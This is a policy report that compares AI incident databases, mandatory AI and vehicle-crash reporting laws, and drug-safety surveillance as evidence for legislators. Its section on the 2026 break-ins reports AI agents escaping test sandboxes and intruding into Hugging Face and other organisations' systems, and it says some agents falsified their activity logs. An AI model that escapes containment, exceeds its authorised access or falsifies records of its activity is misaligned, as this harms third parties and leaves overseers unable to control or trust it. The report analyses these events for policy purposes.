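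Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between event and report for 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles from 2014 to 2025. This is surprisingly long for crashes and other events on public roads. But a few very late reports could have raised the average, so the typical delay may have been much shorter.

A delay of 117 or 485 days would be far too long in an emergency. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that reports can take days, weeks or months to enter a database, and they want warnings within hours or even minutes so that someone can shut down a dangerous system. Legislation is slower, and how much the delay matters depends on how fast the harm grows. If cases double every 3 months, the total grows about 2.4-fold in 117 days and 40-fold in 485 days. If they double every 24 months, it grows by about 12 percent in 117 days and 58 percent in 485 days.

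Cases that never reach the collections probably delay legislators more than cases that arrive late. In the earlier example of a harm that doubles every 3 months, the fifth report arrived after about 20 months when people reported one case in 20. If only one case in 1,000 reached the collection, the fifth report would arrive after about 37 months. The additional 17 months is more than four times the median delay of 117 days. Faster processing would do little to shorten the wait, because the AIM already processes events within four days. Most of the wait probably occurs before a journalist hears of the case.

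### Why companies and governments have not joined in

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would add their own records to a shared pool. Eight years after work on the AIID began, they had not done so as the project intended, which McGregor attributes mainly to lawsuits and politics.

A person who sues for damages has to show harm, and an incident report by definition describes harm. US courts can make a company hand over its internal documents, so an honest report may become evidence against the company that wrote it. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Companies do collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of flaws in their models, which serve some of the same purposes without being called incident reports.

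The AIID began tagging companies' public responses to incidents in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found such responses for only 5.8 percent of the incidents added since then. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, but so could indifference. Agarwal and Nene note that neither the AIID nor AIAAIC offers any reward for reporting. Legal protection might be enough to get companies to report if they are afraid, but if they have nothing to gain, only a legal duty to report or a payment is likely to work.

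McGregor thinks governments find it harder to collect reports about AI than about aircraft or medicines, because records of harm could increase the legal liability of powerful companies. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority to publish hazard data was hard to win and is still in dispute. Sharing information about security flaws is less divisive because it benefits both companies and the public. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and broaden their collection later. H.R. 9333, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting.

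This advice may be politically realistic, but at first it would do little to help a legislator concerned about cloned voices or fake nude pictures, because these are mostly not failures of computer security. McGregor's advice that companies' lawyers turn lessons from incidents into engineering requirements, without creating new liability, has a similar drawback. It could make products safer without adding to the public record.

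### What the collections can still offer

Much of the criticism of these collections comes from inside the AIID, since McGregor is an author of the papers by Mengesha, Abraham, Paeth and their colleagues. Mengesha and colleagues still defend a limited use of the data, arguing that the true amount of harm cannot be lower than what the databases have recorded. They accept that the AIM counts some events several times, but think so much harm goes unreported that its total is still a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm.

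Treating the number of recorded incidents as a minimum is plausible for chatbots and self-harm, where an estimate from usage data runs to millions of conversations a year. It is less safe for a rare event that gets heavy coverage, because duplicate entries could outnumber the real cases. Entries are also allegations, which later investigation may disprove. Even a correct minimum can be too low to be of much use. Three confirmed cases prove that a harm exists, which may be enough to start an inquiry, but a legislature cannot use them to work out how much to spend on preventing it.

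The descriptions in the entries are often more useful than the totals. Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents and found that news reports were good evidence of how people had reacted, although, as critics of the AIID have complained, they seldom contain enough technical detail for an engineer to prevent a repeat. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, seemed to produce the strongest demand for legislation. Large technology companies that had both built and deployed a system often made no formal response. Such evidence helps a legislator see where existing law leaves victims with nobody to hold responsible, even if the sample is not representative.

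Supporters also value the collections as a first record of new kinds of harm, although the collections can rarely be first in the strict sense, because their editors and software work from material that someone else has already published. The Wall Street Journal described the 2019 voice-clone fraud before any collection could draw on its report. Fake nude pictures of schoolgirls in Almendralejo, Spain, became international news in 2023 through a Reuters report that a prosecutor would investigate, so an authority able to act already knew about the case when the story appeared.

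A collection can still be the first place where someone can see a pattern across separate incidents. In MIT's tracker, which uses a language model to classify every AIID entry, the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Someone who had sorted the entries this way in early 2024 could have seen two annual increases, two years before the FBI published its first separate count of AI-related complaints. This would have been a reason to investigate, but weak evidence of growth, because the increases span the year in which the AIID took in too few reports and MIT warns of sampling bias.

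The AIID's most prominent warning about this pattern came in 2026, about three years after the FTC's warning about cloned voices. Its blog announced that deepfake-enabled fraud had become "a default business model", and four days later The Guardian reported, based on what its headline called a study, that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues, who recount the episode, take it as a sign that public demand for such judgements is strong and that they should be made carefully.

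## Mandatory reports from AI developers and vehicle makers

Public incident collections depend mainly on journalists, but the companies that build and run AI systems often know about a failure first, and a law can require them to tell a regulator within days. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow in January 2027. These laws are too new to have produced useful figures, so the main long-running record of mandatory AI reporting covers crashes involving automated vehicles. The newer laws did get an early test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own) being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers.

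### Who must report, and who sees the reports

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that scores credit applicants, and the European Commission lists early detection of risks first among the article's aims. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not apply to Article 55, as the law firm Freshfields points out. Article 55 has its own reporting template, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes.

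In the United States, California's SB 53 came first. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match SB 53 closely but kept a shorter reporting deadline, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The accounting firm KPMG compares both with Illinois's SB 315, which uses a similar idea of a "critical safety incident".

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Timing | Who sees it, and what is published |
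|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National regulators; no routine publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same list, to which the Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators; no routine publication |
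| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency office, or police and similar authorities in the 24-hour cases; an anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
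| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Close to California's list | 72 hours, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which reports yearly |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Close to California's list | Takes effect in January 2027 | The state's emergency management agency, which consults the attorney general |

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those rules, so its starting date may formally stay the same. That would make little practical difference, because a company can hardly be required to report incidents involving a high-risk system until the rules that define one apply.

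In California, AI developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can also submit reports through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public, according to the text of the statute at Counsel Stack, a legal database. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES can pass them to legislators and the governor but is not required to.

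Cal OES has not said how many reports it has received. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether any had come in through the portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, gave no number but said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's case had not met the threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

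The first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An incident that a company reports the following week may not appear in a summary until January 2028. An incident reported to the state within 15 days could therefore take almost another year to reach a legislator who relies on the summaries.

### Why most scams and sexual images fall outside

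In its *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, sets out the four kinds of incident that SB 53 makes reportable:

1. Somebody steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
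3. A catastrophic risk comes about, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The voice-clone fraud of 2019 meets none of these conditions. The criminals stole money rather than model weights, and their software did what they wanted, so nobody lost control of it. They deceived a company executive, whereas the fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer. The €220,000 loss would have had to be about 4,000 times larger to reach $1 billion. Victims of AI-related crime reported losses of $893 million to the FBI for all of 2025, which would fall short even if a single incident had caused them all.

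Synthetic sexual images also fall outside these criteria. They can do lasting damage to a person's mental health and reputation, but the first two categories cover only death or bodily injury that results from stolen weights or a loss of control. When a pupil uses an app to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, no weights have been stolen and no one has lost control of a model.

SB 53 doesn't cover most tools for cloning voices or altering photographs. Training them takes far less computing power than the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and their makers are seldom frontier developers. Adding fraud to the list of reportable incidents would therefore bring in few reports unless legislators also changed who has to file them.

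The EU's definition is broader because it includes breaches of fundamental rights. A sexual image of a real person might qualify under Article 55 if one of the most capable models produced it. Stolen money probably would not qualify. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects, at least where AI systems are concerned.

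Article 73 covers discrimination by credit-scoring models because these models are high-risk systems and illegal discrimination breaches fundamental rights. News-based collections tend to miss this kind of harm. The provider has the data to detect it but will find it only by looking, and reports it only after establishing that its system caused or probably caused the breach.

SB 53 was written to address rare disasters, so these gaps follow from its purpose. A lack of reports under the law therefore does not show whether AI-enabled scams are growing.

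### What five years of crash reports can show

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, used its existing powers in June 2021 to require crash reports from makers and operators of automated vehicles. The order covers both self-driving vehicles and cars whose driver-assistance systems steer and brake under human supervision. A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, regardless of who was at fault. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash, but have had five days since June 2025.

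This is much faster than the 170-day average for self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. NHTSA also publishes the crash reports so outsiders can check its conclusions, though companies can ask it to withhold some details.

For vehicles that drive themselves, the number of reports almost doubled between 2024 and 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | 537 | 1,021 | +90% |
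| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | +228% |
| Reports per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | −42% |

The vehicles drove more than three times as far in 2025, and companies filed fewer reports per mile. A legislator who saw only the first row would miss this and might conclude that the vehicles were becoming more dangerous. The raw count still shows how many crashes other road users and the emergency services had to deal with, and that burden grew.

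The mileage figures are estimates because NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Researchers estimate the totals from company announcements and state filings, which cover different periods and do not always separate driverless trips from those with a safety driver on board. But the estimates would have to be badly wrong to overturn the result. The 2025 rate would equal the 2024 rate if the vehicles had driven about 108 million miles in 2025 instead of the estimated 187 million.

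A rule change may explain part of the fall. In June 2025, NHTSA revised the order to stop requiring reports of crashes that caused only very minor property damage. At the 2024 rate, companies would have filed about 1,760 reports in 2025, roughly 740 more than they did. The new rule seems unlikely to account for the whole gap, since it applied for only half the year. The rate would also fall without any improvement in the software if more of the miles were on quiet roads.

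Comparisons with human drivers are harder. Companies have to report when another vehicle bumps a driverless car at a red light, while two human drivers might exchange insurance details and never tell the police. One crash can also produce several reports, because the manufacturer and the operator may both have to file. For driver-assistance systems, the number of reports depends heavily on what the manufacturer can find out. A company whose cars transmit data after a collision learns of many crashes that a competitor would hear about only if a customer complained, so its cars can look more dangerous than the competitor's.

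Compulsory reports can also leave out the most important fact. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its reports to NHTSA, and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Regulators could catch the omission because there was video of the crash and a badly injured victim, but an AI developer's internal test usually has no outside witness.

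The crash reports have mainly helped NHTSA investigate defects and press companies to recall vehicles, which it can do without new legislation. They are more useful to a legislator than the frontier AI filings mainly because people can calculate a rate from them. A report under SB 53 includes the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but not how many tests or users could have led to the same result.

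### The break-ins of 2026

The best-known break-in took place between July 9 and July 13, 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its test. Hugging Face was also the first to tell the public.

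| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents; OpenAI agents take over a German website |
| July 9–13 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses that its models had entered three organisations' systems |
| August 10 | California officials tell legislators that SB 53 did not require a report |
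| September 4 | Journalists reveal the takeover of the German website |
| September 7 | The European Commission confirms that it is looking into the takeover |
| September 18 | California's governor orders proposals for stricter rules |
| October 14 | Journalists report that the EU's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |
| November 18 | California publishes its proposals |

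A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the threshold, saying that the law was never meant to cover every security breach connected with an AI company, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article by Pho (2026) for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The hacks killed or injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

The deception category came closest to covering the case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that some agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exclusion does not cover this kind of test, as KQED writes it does. OpenAI would still have had to judge that the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts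 that any developer can make that judgement with confidence. There was also no public confirmation that the unreleased model mainly responsible had passed the computing threshold.

In Europe, OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, according to Herbosch, although the wording of the AI Act left room to argue that it did not have to. The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they do not bind companies or courts. It was also unclear whether the act covered a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on July 9, the day the break-in began, which made it easier to argue that the act covered the incident.

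OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident that May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Herbosch suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. Publicity may also explain some of it. Hugging Face had announced the break-in to its systems within days, so OpenAI had little to gain by hiding its role from regulators.

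### Did filings or publicity prompt the response?

In California, Snow told legislators that the state's information about the incidents came from "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation". Bauer-Kahan thought those disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would have received under SB 53. Jacqui Irwin, the other committee's chair, said they had scheduled the hearing before the news broke, so its timing was a coincidence.

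On September 18, 59 days after OpenAI's announcement, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by November 16 how to make loss-of-control incidents such as the break-ins reportable. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) places the order amid growing public alarm. A researcher had added to that alarm the same month by resigning from Anthropic and warning that AI could kill everyone. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI had itself asked in August for SB 53 to be strengthened. The break-ins were therefore a major cause of the order but not the only one.

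The Governor of California published the resulting proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), 120 days after OpenAI's announcement. They include wider incident reporting, independent safety testing and authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Two days earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times, California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state's attorney general could investigate and sue under existing law, but a wider reporting duty needs new legislation.

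The European case is harder to interpret because officials had both a filing and the news. On September 7 a spokesperson said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But he was answering questions about the takeover of the German website, which journalists had revealed three days earlier. The agents had taken over the site in May, about four months before the public learned of it.

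*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office sent its requests for information after it found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. The office had gained its enforcement powers only in August. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. OpenAI's filing may have helped officials decide what to ask, but the visible steps followed news coverage.

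Publicity also led to the discovery of more cases. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. A confidential report to Cal OES might not have had this effect, because SB 53 lets the office share reports with other parts of government but not with other developers. Anthropic's disclosure was also unusual in including a measure of exposure, the number of records searched. This gives a rate of about one case per 47,000 records, which other companies could compare with their own.

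But publicity depends on what companies choose to reveal. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face break-in but limited their review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. It had detected irregular activity in May. Pho reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. KQED notes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models have escaped at companies that didn't disclose it.

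### What an earlier report would have required

A shorter deadline would have made little difference. If SB 53 had covered the break-in, and OpenAI had discovered its role between July 13, when the intrusion ended, and July 21, the law's 15-day deadline would have fallen between July 28 and August 5, at least a week after the company's public announcement. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen between July 16 and July 24, still after the break-in was over.

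Counting the reporting deadline from an earlier event would have changed much more. If the irregular activity in May had been reportable, California would have heard about it by mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack. A report in June might have led officials to ask questions, and legislators would have started with evidence of a near miss instead of a completed break-in, though the report would not have produced a law by July.

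Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. A former OpenAI employee told Pho that SB 1047 would have advanced state policy by about two years. Both have reasons to favor the bill, and neither can show that a report would have arrived before the attack. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets. Khanna would prefer a federal regulator.

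The Institute for Law & AI proposes to make certain events reportable as soon as they happen, whether or not they cause harm. These include a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself, and unauthorised access to an unreleased model's weights. A company can usually tell whether one of these has occurred, but can only guess whether the risk of catastrophe has changed. Companies would also have to report near misses. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold. An Anthropic employee gave some support for this at the hearing when she said that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model.

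Two other proposals would shorten the delays after a report arrives. One would let Cal OES add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation, without waiting for the legislature, and the other would let it send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness. The office would receive many more reports, some trivial, and would need enough skilled staff to sort them. It would also still depend on companies to notice what their agents were doing. The institute therefore recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by not looking.

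## Drug safety reporting: how often and how quickly it finds harm

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. Governments began collecting reports of drug reactions in the 1960s, so the record is far longer than any for AI. *Reporting patterns of adverse drug withdrawal events* (2026) explains that regulators need these reports because the trials before approval are short, enrol few people and include a narrower range of patients than will later take the drug. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people will probably include no cases.

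### How a suspicion becomes a signal

A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine has caused harm can report it to the regulator or the manufacturer without proving the connection. In the United States, reporting is voluntary for these reporters but compulsory for manufacturers. In the EU, manufacturers have 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days to report a non-serious one.

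The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The European Medicines Agency runs a similar database called EudraVigilance, and the World Health Organization's VigiBase combines reports from more than 100 countries. Staff at the agencies screen the reports for signals and pass the most convincing ones to experts. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage:

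| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,765,581 |
| Potential signals that the agency reviewed | 1,201 |
| Confirmed signals that the EU's safety committee assessed | 60 |
| Signals that led the committee to recommend new product information | 26 |

The stages do not match exactly, because national regulators do some of the screening and contributed 27 of the 60 confirmed signals. Another 21 signals were still under assessment at the end of the year. One of the 60 concerned elderly people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The European Commission responded with a formal review.

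Manufacturers have been much less useful for identifying patterns than for supplying individual reports. In a pilot scheme for selected drugs that began in 2018, they sent regulators 61 signals of possible harm, and the safety committee ended up evaluating one. In 2025, the EU dropped the requirement to report such signals.

### The reporting odds ratio

With more than a million reports a year, regulators use software to find combinations of drug and reaction that appear more often than expected. This is called disproportionality analysis, and one common measure is the reporting odds ratio. Here is an invented database of 100,500 reports, 500 of which concern a new drug:

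| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 10 | *b* = 490 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 200 | *d* = 99,800 |

The ratio compares the odds that a report about the new drug concerns liver failure with the same odds for all other drugs:

reporting odds ratio = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) = (10/490) / (200/99,800) ≈ 10.2

Ten reports could be a coincidence, so analysts calculate a 95 percent confidence interval by dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)). Here that factor is about 1.9, so the interval is roughly 5.4 to 19. The whole interval is above 1, so an analyst would normally treat the combination as a signal. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this ratio and three similar measures to 20 years of FAERS reports on an acne drug,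 then checked the results in EudraVigilance.

The method compares reports only with other reports, so it can be used without knowing how many patients took the new drug. Under-reporting also cancels out if it affects every kind of reaction equally. If doctors had reported half as many reactions of every kind to the new drug, *a* would be 5 and *b* would be 245, and the ratio would still be 10.2, though with a wider interval.

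The ratio does not measure risk, so it cannot show whether liver failure affects one user in 100 or one in a million. A drug that caused every kind of reaction twice as often as its competitors would have a ratio of 1 for all of them. Under-reporting is also often uneven. If news coverage led doctors to report 20 old cases of liver failure, the ratio would rise to about 31 even though no more patients had fallen ill. An editorial, *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* (2026), therefore recommends repeating such analyses in a second country's database, where people may report differently.

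### How many reactions go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) provides the standard estimate of under-reporting. It reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, each of which had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94 percent. Drug safety has professional reporters and decades of practice, yet the corresponding reporting rate of 6 percent is barely higher than the 4.8 percent that Anderson found for consumer fraud.

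In the middle half of the studies, between 82 and 98 percent of reactions went unreported. With reporting rates of 2 to 18 percent, two drugs with the same number of reports could differ ninefold in the number of patients harmed. Serious reactions often went unreported too. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95 percent for all reactions and 80 percent for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was still 95 percent for serious reactions.

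Later evidence has not produced a more dependable figure. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Few doctors would overlook it, yet only 4 percent of 674 Canadian cases over six years reached the national reporting programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (2022). At one Australian centre, staff had reported almost 72 percent of 81 severe skin reactions. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British reports with hospital records for 20 kinds of reaction and found between 0 and 130 reports for every 100 hospital episodes. A figure above 100 suggests that the hospital records were incomplete as well.

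Reporting rates also change over time. The FDA received 780,000 reports in 2011 and more than 2.3 million in 2021 (Fronteras Desk, *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*). In the EU, most of the growth in reports seems to have come from patients and relatives reporting minor reactions after the rules changed (*Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, 2026).

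### How long warnings and withdrawals take

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, reference books and medical journals for every prescription drug that a country had withdrawn because of a suspected adverse reaction. For each drug, they looked up when it was launched, when someone first reported the reaction and when the first country withdrew it.

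| Median interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Faster reporting did not lead to faster decisions. Drugs whose adverse reactions were reported soon after launch stayed on sale about as long after the first report as other drugs did. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators struggled to establish whether a drug had caused the reactions, and that they acted inconsistently. Countries did disagree, since 39 percent of the drugs were withdrawn in only one country. Most decisions rested on thin evidence. For 71 percent of the withdrawals, the best evidence available was case reports, which describe individual patients. That share fell to 35 percent for drugs launched from 2000 onwards.

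The improvement after 1960 is probably smaller than it looks, because the data leave out slow withdrawals of recent drugs. The search ended in 2014, so a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if a country had withdrawn it within about nine years, while a drug launched in 1965 could be included even if its withdrawal took almost 50 years.

Most safety problems lead to a warning instead of a withdrawal. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. The FDA took a significant safety action on 32 percent of them, a median of 4.2 years after approval. There were 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label), 59 public safety communications and only 3 withdrawals. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated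 Approval* (2026), which also counted less prominent warnings, found a median of 2.2 years for 52 cancer drugs approved through a faster FDA route.

Four years may be acceptable for a drug that patients will use for decades at a fairly steady rate, but a harm that doubled every 3 months would have doubled about 17 times by then.

The FDA usually acts on the safety signals it publishes. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) traced 603 potential signals the agency found in FAERS from 2008 to 2019. The FDA had reached a decision on 413 of them by December 2021, and 78 percent of those decisions led to action, nearly always a change to the label. None of these changes required a new law. But published research supported the FDA's action in only 17 of the 57 cases for which the study found relevant research. The FDA either had unpublished evidence or was acting on reports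 that nobody had tested thoroughly.

### Thalidomide: a rare and distinctive injury

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. Some of their babies were born with hands or feet attached almost directly to the body. Most doctors had never seen such an injury, so a doctor who saw several cases in a short time had good reason to suspect a common cause and ask what the mothers had taken. The manufacturer withdrew the drug there in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to the injuries. By then it had injured thousands of children.

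Such a striking injury was missed for four years partly because no national office was collecting the scattered cases. *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia* recounts that the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark set up the first spontaneous reporting systems later in the 1960s, and that the World Health Organization began an international programme.

The United States had never approved thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had withheld approval under a 1938 law that required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety. Congress had passed that law after more than 100 people died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine nobody had tested for safety (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*).

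In October 1962, 11 months after thalidomide was withdrawn in Germany, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. They required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA and to prove that their drugs worked. Congress could move quickly partly because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959 and already had a bill under discussion. Thalidomide gave the bill the public support it had lacked.

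Reports of injuries prompted manufacturers and regulators to withdraw thalidomide, which stopped further injuries. The law that followed was aimed at the next dangerous drug and did nothing for the children thalidomide had already injured. This makes drug safety an awkward precedent for collecting reports first and legislating afterwards.

### Rofecoxib: more cases of a common illness

Merck sold rofecoxib, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis, as Vioxx. More than 80 million people took it between its launch in 1999 and September 30, 2004, when Merck withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many patients were elderly, and doctors do not suspect a painkiller when an elderly person with arthritis has a heart attack.

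The first strong evidence came from the VIGOR trial, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had 1.67 serious blood-clotting events, such as heart attacks, per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.70 for naproxen, according to GPnotebook's *VIGOR study*. The FDA had the results in June 2000. But the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and the second explanation initially prevailed. A later trial, APPROVe, gave 2,586 patients either rofecoxib or a placebo for three years, according to the French drug bulletin Prescrire. Because APPROVe used a placebo, another drug's protective effect could not explain the extra heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib the month the results emerged.

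Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, checked when reports in VigiBase could have revealed the link between rofecoxib and heart attacks. The combination first passed their threshold for a signal in the last quarter of 2004, just after the drug's withdrawal.

That result probably makes the reports look less informative than they were. Patadia and colleagues searched for "acute myocardial infarction" and two narrower terms, which would miss a report filed as "myocardial infarction". *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of the rofecoxib reports in the FDA's data from 1999 onwards. A regulator could therefore have seen a pattern, but could not have told from the reports whether rofecoxib was the cause. Reports about celecoxib,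 a similar painkiller still on sale, looked much the same, and both drugs were popular with patients already at risk of heart disease.

Publicity then distorted the record. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported to VigiBase, 93 percent had happened before the withdrawal, but the reports arrived only after the risk had become public. The signal was strongest in 2006 and 2008, when nobody had taken the drug for years. Lawsuits may have contributed, since reports from lawyers in the FDA's data increased substantially between the publication of VIGOR and the label warning of April 2002, while the number from doctors stayed the same.

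Merck might have been able to recognise the danger of rofecoxib sooner from its own trials. Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled 30 of them, with 20,152 participants, and concluded that the risk was apparent more than three years before the drug's withdrawal, HealthDay reported. Patients on rofecoxib had a 35 percent higher risk of death or a clotting event by June 2001, and 43 percent by September 2004, according to Medical Xpress (2009). Merck called the methods flawed, and MDedge noted that all the researchers had worked as consultants for people suing the company. The researchers had obtained the data through those lawsuits, so outsiders could not have done the analysis in 2001.

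### Why distinctive harms are easier to detect

The difference between the two cases can be put as a formula. If a drug multiplies the rate of an injury by *R*, the share of cases among its users that the drug caused is

(*R* − 1)/*R*.

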